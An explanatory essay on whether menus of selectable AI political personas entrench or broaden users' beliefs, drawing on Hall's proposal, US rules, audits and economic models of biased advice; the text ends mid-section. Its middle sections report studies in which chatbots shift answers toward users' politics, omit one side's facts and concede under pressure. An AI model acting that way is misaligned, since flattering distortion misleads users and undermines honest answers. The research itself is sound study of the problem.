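# Do menus of selectable AI viewpoints entrench or broaden users' beliefs?

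## What a menu of AI viewpoints is, and the dispute about it

A viewpoint menu lets the user of an AI chatbot choose the political or moral outlook it answers from, such as conservative, progressive or libertarian. Each option is a persona. A developer creates a persona by instructing a language model, the software that generates a chatbot's text, to answer from a stated outlook, sometimes with a matching set of sources. Supporters expect these menus to introduce people to views other than their own, while critics expect people to pick the view they already hold and become more certain of it.

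The fullest public case for a viewpoint menu is *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, a 2025 post by Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford. His running example is whether the law should restrict gender-affirming medical care for minors, meaning treatments such as puberty blockers and hormones for young people whose gender identity differs from their sex at birth.

A neutral default gives users an answer without requiring them to choose a viewpoint. The answer summarises what supporters and opponents of restriction argue and is written to favour neither. People can disagree about what counts as neutral. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, proposes surveying people on each side about whether an answer fairly represents their view, then choosing the answer with the highest approval from whichever side approves of it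 least. Under this test, an answer that 65% of progressives and 65% of conservatives call fair would rank above one that 80% of progressives and 50% of conservatives call fair. Hall (2026) warned in *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics* that even-handedness can leave users with no clear sense of what is going on, because some chatbots offer so many sides of an issue.

Under silent personalization, the model infers the user's views from their words, history or memory and tailors its answer to them without saying so. In Hall's example, the chat history suggests the user is passionate about trans inclusion, so the answer makes the best case against restriction. It omits data suggesting that some treatments may harm children, and the stricter guidelines that several European countries have adopted. In real products, the tilt looks small so far. Princeton researchers audited 160 users'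 accounts and found that memory moved answers slightly toward the user's own party (CITP Blog, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, 2026).

With a menu, the user chooses the perspective from which the AI analyses a question, such as an "LGBTQ+ Rights lens" or a conservative one. Someone who picks the first may read the same paragraph, word for word, that silent personalization would have produced. But this user knows the slant, having asked for it, and has at least seen the name of an alternative. Much of the dispute over menus is about how much that knowledge matters.

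### Hall's proposal

Hall published his case for a "menu of ideological lenses" in December 2025. His main reason is that software is bad at guessing what people want when they ask a political question. They may be ambivalent, angry or testing boundaries, and a model that guesses will drift toward agreeing with them. He points to an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI soon withdrew because it made the model unusually flattering. With a menu, users choose the outlook they want, so the model doesn't have to guess.

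To see how this might feel in use, Hall built a small web app. The user types a political question and first gets a neutral answer. To produce that answer, Hall drew on the standing instructions about political topics that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI give their own chatbots, and sent them with the question to Google's Gemini model. The app then offers a list of personas. All the personas use the same model; Hall changed only its instructions, adding a short description of each outlook and some recommended reading. He calls the result a rough prototype. One reader asked in the comments how he had chosen the five perspectives, and why there was no Green, social democrat or old-school Republican among them. This is a fair question, because choosing five perspectives also means deciding which views to leave out.

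Hall then sketched three ways to build the choice into a commercial chatbot.

- **Invitation during the conversation.** The chatbot answers, then invites the user to read a deeper analysis by a persona with an open point of view. Hall thinks this the simplest layout, but if users rarely accept the invitation it solves nothing.
- **Side-by-side answers.** The chatbot prints answers from different viewpoints next to each other. Everyone meets more than one view, at the price of more reading, and somebody still has to decide which views to print.
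- **Persona chosen in advance.** The user picks an outlook before asking anything political, and the chatbot keeps to it. Hall calls this a "persona marketplace".

The last of these worried him most. Most conversations with a chatbot have nothing to do with politics, so a compulsory choice at the start would be a nuisance. Users might also forget what they had chosen, and Hall asked "whether they would end up in echo chambers", where people hear only views like their own. He had raised the same doubt earlier, in an interview with Harrison (2025) in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*. There he called it a good idea for companies to offer models with different politics, because no single company would then seem to dictate values to everyone. But he also asked whether it was good or bad that an AI chosen for its values "only tells you things you already believe".

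DepolarizingGPT is a precedent for the side-by-side layout. It gives three answers to every prompt, one from the left, one from the right and one from a position meant to integrate the two. In *How artificial intelligence can be used to reduce polarization*, Rozado and McIntosh presented it as a remedy for echo chambers. Its makers trained the left-wing voice on content from publications such as *The Atlantic* and *The New Republic*, and the right-wing voice on *National Review* and *City Journal*, among others. Users can't select only the viewpoints they agree with, because they don't select viewpoints at all, which also means that DepolarizingGPT isn't a menu.

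Who should write the personas is also unsettled. Hall suggests that companies could work with political groups, open a marketplace to third parties, or build personas in-house from the published texts and speeches of well-known politicians. He notes that the difference between a respectful persona and a caricature is small. A progressive who opens a badly written conservative persona will find a straw man and may well leave with a lower opinion of conservatives.

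Hall did not claim to know how this would turn out. He listed several things companies should study, including whether people become better informed through explicit choice or through quiet personalization. He disclosed consulting income from Meta and from a16z crypto, an investment firm, and by March 2026 he was advising Forum AI, a company that evaluates how chatbots handle politics.

### Rules and products

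On 11 December 2025, the week before the post appeared, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles from a July 2025 executive order, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The neutrality principle prohibits developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

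A persona that the user selects by name fits that exception. Silent personalization is a harder case. Hall reads the memorandum as encouraging models to infer what users want, but it contains no such instruction, and a slant that the user never requested and cannot see is hardly "readily accessible". The memorandum is also narrower than the public argument about it might suggest, because it covers only models that agencies buy, not the chatbots that companies offer to everyone else. It lapses after two years unless the budget director extends it. The Pentagon followed with guidance for its own buyers in October 2026 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

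The more relevant text for consumer products is a draft policy statement from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which took comments on it until 31 July 2026. Under the draft, a company that distorts its AI's answers for undisclosed ideological ends could be deceiving its customers. According to *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, a company can avoid this by disclosing its system's priorities repeatedly and conspicuously. A labelled persona provides much of that disclosure, though perhaps less if the user chose it months ago and no longer sees the label.

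AI companies had considered the idea well before these rules. In *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (February 2023), OpenAI promised to let users define their AI's values "within broad bounds", partly because letting a single company settle such matters alone would concentrate too much power. It also warned that taking customization to the extreme would risk "sycophantic AIs that mindlessly amplify people's existing beliefs". Sycophancy here means an AI's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even when that makes its answers less accurate or leaves out considerations they need. OpenAI left open where the bounds should lie. ChatGPT later gained settings, described in OpenAI's *The power of personalized AI*, in which users write down the traits they want it to have and any rules it should follow. These settings are blank fields, with no list of outlooks to choose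 from.

Other companies use their AI's political slant as a selling point. An early example was GIPPR, whose makers advertised its conservative values in Fox Business' *New conservative AI chatbot drops, named after President Reagan*. The social network Gab has an AI called Arya. In an email to users quoted by the Blue Square Alliance, a campaign group against antisemitism, Gab's chief executive promoted Arya's right-wing leaning as "a foundational feature". Truth Social, President Trump's network, has Truth Search. An iPhone app, Resolve TOK's *Spectives*, comes closest to Hall's design by offering "One MAGA AI, One Liberal AI", in effect a menu of two viewpoints.

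Such products already let people choose an AI by its politics, but people can also do this without them. Dennis Petri, who turned down an invitation to help train a conservative chatbot, points out in Christian Daily International's *The danger of trusting a chatbot with the right opinions* that anyone can tell an ordinary chatbot in plain language to answer as a conservative, a Marxist or a medieval Scholastic. A menu shows the options to people who would never have thought of typing such an instruction.

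### What "entrench" and "broaden" mean

Entrenching here means making a person's existing view more extreme, or making the person more certain of it or less open to reasons against it. Broadening means improving a person's knowledge of other views and the reasons for them, or their readiness to revise their own view, whether or not their position changes. A single conversation can do both.

For example, an imagined user named Rosa leans toward restricting gender-affirming care for minors. She opens a conservative persona and learns about the stricter European guidelines, which move her further toward restriction. Then she opens a progressive persona, which gives her reasons she had not heard before and makes her less sure of her view. It also describes people who share her view as indifferent to suffering, which she resents.

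| Outcome | How a researcher could measure it | Rosa before | Rosa after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Scale from 0 (no restriction) to 10 (total ban) | 7 | 8 |
| Extremity | Distance from the scale's midpoint, 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Certainty | How sure she is, from 0 to 100 | 80 | 65 |
| Factual knowledge | Correct answers to ten questions on the subject | 3 | 6 |
| Understanding of opponents | Reasons she can give that opponents would accept as theirs | 1 | 3 |
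| Hostility to opponents | Coldness toward them, from 0 to 100 | 60 | 70 |

Researchers would conclude that the menu had made Rosa more extreme if they measured only her position, and that it had succeeded if they measured only her knowledge. The definition of entrenching includes both certainty and extremity, but Rosa became less certain as she became more extreme. Her move from 7 to 8 is also not obviously harmful, since a true fact caused it.

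The gap between groups is the distance between the average positions of people who start on opposite sides. Suppose Rosa's side averages 7 and the other side averages 3, a gap of 4. If everyone on her side moves to 8 and the other side doesn't move, the gap grows to 5. If one persuasive persona moves everyone on both sides up by a point, the gap is still 4. The gap can widen even while each side comes to understand the other better.

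Some of the disagreement about menus therefore arises because the two sides are concerned with different outcomes. Hall's concern is knowledge and understanding. He grants that the facts the user in his example loses to silent personalization might not have changed anyone's mind, but says they would have left the user better equipped to talk with people who feel differently. Critics of AI with chosen politics mostly speak of polarization, which can mean more extreme views, more hostility or a wider gap between groups. Evidence about learning does not settle the question of polarization, or vice versa.

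### The argument that menus entrench

In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) warns that if the market offers many ideologically distinct AIs, users might gravitate to the ones that reinforce their existing beliefs, deepening societal divides. Rozado also helped build DepolarizingGPT, which is consistent with this concern because it shows users every view at once instead of letting them pick one. Petri describes a chatbot tuned to its user's side as "a machine built to tell you what you already think". In *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, researchers at the Brookings think tank likewise reject alternative models that lean conservative, arguing that these would further polarize people who already get their information in separate silos.

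As a chain of premises, the argument runs:

1. Given a menu, people mostly pick a like-minded persona, one that leans their own way.
2. That persona supplies agreement. It supports the user's view and leaves out or weakens the reasons against it.
3. Hearing agreement makes people more extreme, more certain or less open to the other side's reasons.
4. Without the menu, the same people would have heard more of the other side.

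The conclusion depends on all four claims, and the claim that personas supply agreement is less certain than it looks. Brookings researchers gave two political quizzes to seven chatbots, repeating each question three times. Arya answered almost every question as a conservative would, though its answer changed between repetitions on 42.5% of the questions. Truth Search cited only a handful of outlets, all of them conservative, yet it scored left of centre on both quizzes. The researchers acknowledge that a forced-choice quiz is a poor substitute for ordinary conversation, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a persona's answers match its label.

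Whether the claim about what people would otherwise have heard holds depends on what the menu replaces. It is plausible if the menu replaces a good neutral default, which would have given both sides where the like-minded persona gives one. It fails if the menu replaces strong silent personalization, or if the user would otherwise have installed Arya, because the user would have got a one-sided answer anyway. Hall argues mainly against silent personalization, while his critics tend to have a balanced answer in mind, so the two camps often compare the menu with different things. If personalization in current products is as faint as the Princeton audit suggests, the critics' comparison is more realistic for now.

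In Hall's prototype, everyone gets a neutral answer before the list of personas appears. The case that menus entrench beliefs is strongest when users choose a persona in advance, because they then never see the neutral answer.

### The argument that menus broaden

Hall's case draws on an old liberal idea, which he traces through John Stuart Mill and Oliver Wendell Holmes: citizens should meet rival claims and judge among them for themselves. Its premises are these:

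1. A menu makes rival views visible and cheap. The user sees that they exist and can read one with a single tap.
2. Enough people open a persona that does not lean their way.
3. Hearing it informs them or moves them.
4. When a slant is declared, users can discount it, as they might discount a salesman's praise of his own goods.

A menu makes the opposing views it lists visible and easy to reach almost by definition. That does little by itself, since a newsstand does the same for rival newspapers and readers can still ignore them. The effect depends mainly on whether people open the opposing persona, and side-by-side answers are the only layout that shows them the other view without that step.

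Unlike the rest of the argument, discounting could help even a user who never opens an opposing persona. If Rosa knows that an answer comes from a conservative persona, she can treat it as one side's case and be a little less sure of her own view. But a label shows only the direction of a slant, not its size, and discounting cannot supply a fact that the persona left out. A wrong label is worse than none. Judging by the Brookings quizzes, someone who reads Truth Search's answers as conservative and corrects for that would be correcting in the wrong direction. Users may also want the slant and see no reason to discount it, which is roughly what Petri suspects of the people who want a conservative chatbot.

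Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* describes a healthy future in which many AI models compete to offer different, informed political views, and a dystopian one in which billionaires control what amounts to a new media system. Rozado warns that if most AIs lean the same way, the public may too, and that a society with fewer perspectives is worse at solving complex problems. On this reasoning, a menu could be worth having even if it did nothing for the individual user, because the alternative might be a single default that shifts everyone's views in the same direction. Measuring the gap between groups would not reveal this shift, since both sides would move the same way.

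The two arguments are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Most people might choose a persona that agrees with them, while a sizeable minority tries others. Agreement could harden the first group's views, and an opposing persona could inform the second group. Whether the menu mostly entrenches or broadens beliefs then depends on the size of each group, the strength of each effect, and what people in each group would have read without the menu.

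## Whether choosing your AI's viewpoint counts as sycophancy

Critics of viewpoint menus often describe a like-minded persona as flattery that users choose for themselves. Whether that counts as sycophancy depends on the definition. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) adopts a narrow one, under which an answer is sycophantic if the AI moves it toward what the user believes. Researchers can easily measure this by changing the user's view, keeping the question the same, and checking whether the answer changes. But the definition doesn't separate harmful agreement from harmless tact.

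*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter test with three conditions. The user must give a cue, such as a belief or a preference, and the answer must shift toward it. The shift must also make the answer worse, for example by getting facts wrong, letting a doubtful premise pass, sounding too certain or leaving out relevant alternatives. Agreement or warmth alone doesn't meet the test, though an answer can meet it without containing a falsehood. The researchers have tried the test on only 48 examples, so nobody knows yet how consistently people would apply it.

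Suppose Rosa, the imagined user who leans toward restricting gender-affirming care for minors, asks whether any European countries have tightened their guidelines. Several have, so a chatbot can say yes without being sycophantic, even though the answer fits her view. But suppose she asks what to think, and the chatbot leaves out the main arguments against restriction because it has guessed her view. That answer would be sycophantic even if every sentence in it were true.

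### Three routes to an agreeable answer

An AI can give an answer the user likes because it inferred the user's view, because the user stated it, or because the user picked a persona. Researchers tend to use different terms for these cases. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) notes that some call a model's adaptation "steerability" when it is deliberately prompted, while others study much the same behaviour as sycophancy. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026) distinguishes the two by the wording of the prompt. "You are a…" deliberately gives the model a role, whereas "I am a…" describes the user and may change the answer without the user intending it.

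Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested all three routes in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. They gave 13 models short news items, based on 450 policy dilemmas, with evidence for both the left and the right. Three AI judges, two of which were among the 13 models, scored the models' commentaries from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). Some prompts described the user's political type without giving an opinion, and others gave an opinion without a description.

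All 13 models moved toward the position they associated with a description of the user, and most moved toward a stated opinion. Models that moved more in response to descriptions tended to move less in response to opinions. When a user described as a committed conservative argued for a left-wing position, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B moved almost seven points to the right, toward the view they associated with conservatives and away from the one the user had just expressed. A menu lets users choose a viewpoint, so the model doesn't have to infer one from a description, but a persona called "conservative" still combines opinions that a particular conservative may not share.

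The commentary also became less complete, omitting one side's facts or arguments in 9% of cases with no information about the user, 20% with a description and 28% with an opinion. Li and colleagues' test is meant to detect this kind of damage.

Fu and colleagues then gave five of the models a left-wing, centrist or right-wing persona. The persona explained between 11% and 25% of the variation in the model's political position, but at most 1.3% of the variation in how far the user's description or opinion moved it. Picking a persona therefore doesn't remove sycophancy. A conservative who talks to a conservative persona may get the persona's own lean plus a further shift toward what the user has said. The study measured single replies, and the AI judges' scores correlated only moderately (0.63) with human ratings, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its exact size.

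### How far models accommodate users without a menu

Hall's main argument for menus is that the alternative, silent personalization, is worse. Three audits from 2026 help show how much AIs already accommodate users.

The most alarming evidence comes from *AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to play users of five political types, from far left to far right. The simulated users argued with ChatGPT or Grok, xAI's chatbot, about immigration, elections and vaccines, and tried to persuade the chatbot without naming their own ideology. Each political type argued in three tones, with 100 runs for every combination. The paper reports that the chatbots moved toward the user's initial viewpoint in 60–90% of conversations.

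That range is probably too high for ordinary users. The simulated user judged whether it had persuaded the chatbot, and ended the conversation with one codeword if it had and another if it had given up. It also debated tirelessly and held a consistent ideology, which made its politics easy to infer. Bisbee and colleagues call their own estimates a ceiling. They did rule out one obvious problem by finding that the simulated user rarely gave way to the chatbot.

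After the debates, the researchers asked the chatbots factual questions, including whether many illegal immigrants voted in the 2020 US presidential election. ChatGPT gave a flat no in roughly 60–70% of conversations with the far-right user, and in more than 85% with centrist and liberal users. When asked whether vaccines do more harm than good, it said no almost every time, whoever was asking. Its answers varied with the user's politics on the election question, where it could hedge by mentioning "concerns" or "allegations", but not on the vaccine question, where hedging would have looked like medical misinformation.

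Bisbee and colleagues also examined 7,674 political conversations in WildChat, a public archive of real chatbot exchanges. They scored partisan vocabulary, such as "illegal immigrant" versus "undocumented worker", on a scale from −1 to 1. A one-point difference in the user's wording was associated with a 0.32-point difference in ChatGPT's. This is better evidence about real users but weaker evidence of sycophancy, since ChatGPT can repeat a user's term without endorsing their view.

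Unlike the simulated debates, where the user's politics had to be inferred, *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) used prompts in which the user declared them. The study covers 30,990 responses from six models, mostly to survey questions from the Pew Research Center. Its central comparison uses the 500 Pew questions that divide Democrats and Republicans most. With no introduction, the models answered more like Democrats than Republicans on 70–77% of these questions. When the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", the share fell to 14–43%. The matching sentence from a progressive Democrat raised it to 85–93%.

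On the researchers' main measure, the rightward shift was eight times the leftward one. This is partly because models that already answer like Democrats have little room to move further left, and perhaps also because they already answer as if their audience leans left. When asked which answer the person wanted to hear, with nothing in the prompt about that person, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time.

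It's less clear that all of this is sycophancy. A model could treat "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request for a conservative answer, in which case the experiment measured something close to a persona menu. Törnberg and Schimmel reply that the models that started furthest left shifted the most to the right, whereas a model with firm political commitments should resist an instruction. That isn't convincing, because if all six models followed the same instruction, they would end up in roughly the same place, and those that started furthest left would shift the most. The models' answers about what the asker wanted to hear are better evidence for Törnberg and Schimmel's interpretation, though they accept that some instruction-following almost certainly contributes.

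The Princeton audit on the CITP Blog is the closest to everyday use. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine installed a browser extension that sent election questions through their own accounts. The extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated every answer from −3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans), with the memory setting hidden from them.

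ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary, so the researchers used the difference between two memory-off answers as a baseline. Turning memory on added 0.12 standard deviations to that difference, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Answers moved 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's own party. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate outright, and the slant seemed to lie in what the answers emphasised. The results are preliminary, and they may understate personalization because a chatbot can often see a user's name and approximate location even when memory is off.

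These findings are reasonably consistent, in that models accommodate users a lot when they argue at length or announce a political identity, and only a little when the model has just stored history and a plain question. This slightly weakens Hall's argument. A menu replaces the model's guess about what the user wants, but in current products that guess seems to affect answers less than the user's own words do, and users will keep expressing opinions after they pick a persona.

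### Testing the definition on cases

When a progressive picks a conservative persona, the answer moves away from what the user believes, so it can't be sycophantic on the narrow definition. It could still become sycophantic in two ways. The persona could concede without a good reason when the progressive argues back. That is ordinary sycophancy inside a persona, and Fu and colleagues' results suggest it would happen. Or the persona could present such a weak version of conservatism that the progressive feels confirmed.

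Suppose a student preparing for a debate asks for the strongest case for restriction. Read literally, the answer seems to fail Li and colleagues' test, because the AI followed the student's stated preference and left out the other side. That can't be right, since the student asked for only one side. Bisbee and colleagues excluded requests like this from their analysis of real conversations because the chatbot was following instructions. It makes more sense to judge completeness against what the user asked for. The answer would be sycophantic if it included false claims that suited the student or said that opponents have no serious reply. The student didn't ask for either, and both would leave the student worse prepared for the debate.

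A persona has less freedom on factual questions than on matters of judgment. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) distinguishes informational sycophancy, which is going along with a user's false claims, from cognitive sycophancy, which is going along with a user's judgments uncritically. A user who chooses a conservative persona invites conservative judgments, but not a different answer about who voted in 2020. A developer could check that personas agree on the facts by asking each one on the menu the same factual questions. The personas may differ in which facts they mention first and how much weight they give them, but they should not contradict one another about what happened.

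A selected viewpoint is hardest to defend when the user chose it once and then forgot. Someone might pick a libertarian persona in January to ask about taxes, then ask about vaccine mandates in June with the persona still on. The user did choose it, but for another subject, and no longer remembers doing so.

Experiments with stored memories show how much an old setting might affect a chatbot's answers. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) ran 3,000 trials in which six models answered questions about the 2026 midterms from fixed search results, varying only the stored note about the user. A note that the user preferred a certain publisher made that publisher 33–39 percentage points more likely to be among the first three sources cited. A note that the user distrusted mainstream media increased citations of sources carrying misinformation or conspiracy theories by 6.3 percentage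 points, although distrusting mainstream media isn't a request for conspiracy theories. For a user who has forgotten the setting, a persona works much like silent personalization, unless the label appears on every answer and the chatbot asks again when the subject changes.

### Whether consent removes the fault

The best argument that choosing an AI's viewpoint isn't sycophancy is that the user isn't deceived. A sycophantic chatbot appears to have assessed the user's view and found it sound, when it would have praised the opposite view just as readily. A user who opens a persona labelled "conservative" knows whose case she is reading, as she would with a copy of *National Review*. Refusing her request would also mean that a company decides which political arguments an adult may ask for.

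OpenAI's rules partly support this. Its *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists "Don't be sycophantic" and "Assume an objective point of view" among the February 2025 version's user-level rules, which users can override. But in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI also promises never to use system messages, the standing instructions behind a chatbot, to intentionally compromise objectivity in ChatGPT. A persona written by OpenAI would resemble such an instruction, except that the user would have chosen it. OpenAI would have to decide whether the user's choice makes the persona compatible with that promise.

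One objection is that nobody can knowingly agree to miss a fact they have never heard of. Rosa knows that a conservative persona will favour restriction, so she can agree to that. She can agree to its omissions only in a much weaker sense, because she doesn't know which studies it will leave out or whether they would have mattered to her.

Another objection is that doing exactly what someone orders can itself be sycophantic. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's description of sycophants, who may "satisfy the letter of your instructions regardless of long-term consequences". On this view, a persona that keeps agreeing with the user because they once asked it to is clearly sycophantic. But the objection can be too broad. If any obedience that might be bad for the user in the long run counts as sycophancy, then a chatbot that writes the debating student's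 brief is sycophantic, and so is a bookshop that sells only what its customers order.

Consent therefore removes some of the fault, because the user knows which side the answer is on. It doesn't excuse false statements of fact, and it excuses only the omissions the user could have expected. So choosing a viewpoint isn't sycophancy in itself, but the chosen persona can still be sycophantic. One test is to ask the same persona the same question from a progressive's account and a conservative's. If its answer shifts toward the views of whoever is asking, it is sycophantic despite its label. A developer could also have each persona end with the best objection to its argument, which would add a sentence to the answer but leave out much less.

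### What users learn from a tilted adviser

Much of the defence of labelled personas rests on the idea that people can allow for a slant they know about. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, use an economic model to work out when they can. In the model, an AI knows more than the user about a fact relevant to the user's decision. Its goals are to be accurate and to make the user feel well off. The second goal gives it an incentive to tilt its advice toward what the user would like to believe.

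Some users expect the AI's political tilt and subtract it, so it doesn't mislead them on average. They still learn less than they would from an honest adviser, because the AI's messages depend less on the facts. Suppose a tariff might do no damage, slight damage or serious damage. If the AI always makes the damage sound one step milder than it is, a user who knows this can correct for it. But if the AI gives the same soothing answer whether the damage is slight or serious, even a user who knows about the tilt can't tell which it is.

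Users who underestimate the tilt do worse because they mistake the AI's political accommodation for information, so their political preferences start to distort their beliefs about facts. In the model, this leads to polarization and radicalization. People who start out less informed, and so most need good advice, also receive less informative and more slanted advice in the model.

One surprising prediction is that the distortion is smallest when what people want to be true matches what they already believe, and matters most when the two diverge. Someone who favours a tariff but suspects that it's failing is therefore more at risk than someone who favours it and is confident that it works, even though most discussion of echo chambers is about the confident supporter. The doubtful supporter could have learned something from a straight answer.

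How large a mistake users would have to make before advice drove them apart is easier to see in a simpler model by Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. Two users start on opposite sides. The AI sends both the same evidence, but tilts each message toward the recipient's side by an amount β. Each user expects a tilt of β̂ and subtracts it. If *w* is the weight that users give to the advice, and *G* is the gap between them at the start, then:

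change in the gap = *w* × [2(β − β̂) − *G*]

With a starting gap of 4 and a weight of 0.5, if both users judge the tilt correctly, the gap changes by 0.5 × (0 − 4) = −2, leaving them 2 apart. Both have moved toward the same evidence, even though both got slanted versions of it. If each underestimates the tilt by 1, the gap shrinks only to 3, and if each underestimates it by 3, the gap grows to 5. An error of 2, half the original gap, leaves the gap unchanged.

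In this model, a tilted adviser brings people's views closer together unless they misjudge the tilt badly. A persona's label helps less than it might because the formula depends on the size of the tilt as well as its direction. The model also assumes that every message contains the evidence with something added, so it doesn't cover a persona that leaves the evidence out, which is the danger in Egorov and Sonin's result. Experiments on sycophantic advice and on labelled bias test parts of this with real people.

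### The rational case for a like-minded adviser

There is an old argument for preferring a like-minded persona. *The value of biased information* (Calvert, 1985) showed that a rational person who wants only to make good decisions should sometimes seek advice from their own side. This result does not depend on such advice being cheaper or more pleasant. The reason, according to *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998), is that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser is a warning that a neutral adviser cannot give.

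In an example with invented numbers, Rosa has to choose between policies A and B, and thinks there is a 0.7 probability that A is better. She can consult an adviser who leans toward A, as she does, or one who leans toward B. Each adviser recommends their favored policy with probability 0.95 when it is the better one, and with probability 0.5 when it is not.

Suppose the like-minded adviser recommends B. The probability that A is better and the adviser still recommends B is 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035. The probability that B is better and the adviser recommends it is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Rosa's belief in A should therefore fall to 0.035 ÷ (0.035 + 0.15), or about 0.19. The same method gives the other results.

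| Adviser | Recommends | How often | Rosa's belief in A afterwards | Rosa chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | A | 81.5% | 0.82 | A |
| Like-minded | B | 18.5% | 0.19 | B |
| Opposing | A | 36.5% | 0.96 | A |
| Opposing | B | 63.5% | 0.55 | A |

Rosa chooses A whatever the opposing adviser recommends, so she is right 70% of the time, the same as with no advice. With the like-minded adviser, she changes her mind when it recommends against A, and she is right 81.5% of the time overall. If she consulted both and their errors were independent, she would be right 82.5% of the time, so adding the opposing adviser gains her only one percentage point.

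The result depends on how sure Rosa is at the start. The opposing adviser could also change her decision if she started below a probability of about 0.66, and neither adviser could if she started above about 0.91. The result also holds only if decisions are all that matter. Nearly two times in three, the opposing adviser leaves her at 0.55, much less certain than she was. That counts as a gain under the definition of broadening used for menus, even though she still chooses A.

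The argument also assumes that the two advisers are equally well informed. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) shows that when they are not, a leader may do better to replace an ally with a more biased adviser who knows more. This matters less on a menu like Hall's than with human advisers, because every persona uses the same model.

Whether the persona can dissent matters far more. If a developer instructs it always to argue for A, it recommends A with probability 1 whether A is better or not. Its recommendation gives Rosa no information, so her belief should stay at 0.7, and she is right 70% of the time. If she mistakes it for the honest like-minded adviser, she will move to 0.82 every time she asks, becoming more certain without having learned anything. People may be prone to this mistake. Research cited in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*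 shows that people who judge a source by whether it agrees with their own reasoning come to overtrust like-minded sources, even when that reasoning is only slightly biased.

A persona doesn't have to dissent very often to be useful. If it wrongly recommends B in 5% of the cases where A is better, it improves Rosa's decisions as long as it recommends B in more than about 12% of the cases where B is better. No published test shows whether the personas on any menu reach that level. Arya, which answered nearly every question in the Brookings quizzes as a conservative would, doesn't look promising, although evidence should rarely change its answers in a quiz about values. Sycophancy makes the threshold harder to reach, because a sycophantic persona will dissent least when Rosa has told it what she thinks. It could help to replace an instruction like "make the conservative case", which rules out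 dissent, with "judge this as a well-informed conservative would, and say so when the evidence favours the other side".

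## Which viewpoint people choose

Both arguments about menus depend on which persona people choose. Research on news helps because people have been choosing between outlets with known politics for much longer than between chatbots.

### Selective exposure in news

Selective exposure means choosing information because it agrees with what one already believes. The idea goes back to the psychologist Leon Festinger's *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* (1957). Festinger argued that people feel discomfort, or dissonance, when their beliefs clash with each other or with what they have done. They can reduce it by seeking information that supports their beliefs or actions and avoiding information that doesn't. In an early study, people who had just bought a car read more advertisements for that car than for the ones they had considered and rejected. Festinger allowed one exception, which is that people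 may seek out the opposing case when the discomfort becomes almost unbearable, because it helps them change their minds.

Early experiments on whether people prefer information that supports their views gave mixed results, and for a while many psychologists doubted that they do. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) then combined 91 studies with nearly 8,000 participants. On average, participants preferred supporting information to challenging information by 0.36 standard deviations, choosing it roughly twice as often.

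People's preference for information that supported their view was stronger when the subject touched their values, when they were closed-minded, and when they were unsure of their view. It was weaker when they had received support for their view before choosing. It reversed when the challenging information was useful for a task, so a student preparing for a debate has a good reason to open an opposing persona.

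The finding about uncertainty is more worrying. In Egorov and Sonin's model, a doubtful tariff supporter has more to lose from slanted advice than a confident one, and the finding suggests that the doubtful supporter is also more likely to seek reassurance.

People respond to a source's name as well as its content. In *Red Media, Blue Media*, Iyengar and Hahn (2009) showed Americans real news headlines and randomly attributed each one to Fox News, CNN, NPR or the BBC. Republicans and conservatives preferred headlines with the Fox logo and avoided CNN and NPR. Democrats and liberals avoided Fox and divided their attention between CNN and NPR. Because the logos were random, differences between the stories can't explain these preferences. The pattern appeared even for crime and travel stories, where a political slant would hardly matter.

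Garrett (2009), in *Politically Motivated Reinforcement Seeking*, argued that seeking agreement and avoiding disagreement are separate motives that researchers had treated as one. The evidence came from a telephone survey of 1,510 Americans before the 2004 presidential election. People who used online sources heard more arguments for their own side, but no fewer for the other side.

Adding a neutral answer to a menu of conservative and progressive personas could separate seeking agreement from avoiding disagreement. Suppose Rosa leans toward restricting gender-affirming care. If she can choose only between the two personas, either motive leads her to the conservative one. If the menu also has a neutral answer, she is seeking agreement when she picks the conservative persona over it, and avoiding disagreement when she picks the neutral answer over the progressive persona.

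### Why estimates of selectivity differ

Estimates of how selective people are depend on how researchers measure it. Surveys rely on memory and on how people interpret the question. *The Immensely Inflated News Audience* (Prior 2009) compared survey answers with records of what people watched and found that respondents overstated their viewing of network news about threefold on average. According to the CITP Blog, survey estimates of the share of US adults who have used AI for election information range from 8% to 40%, depending on how researchers ask.

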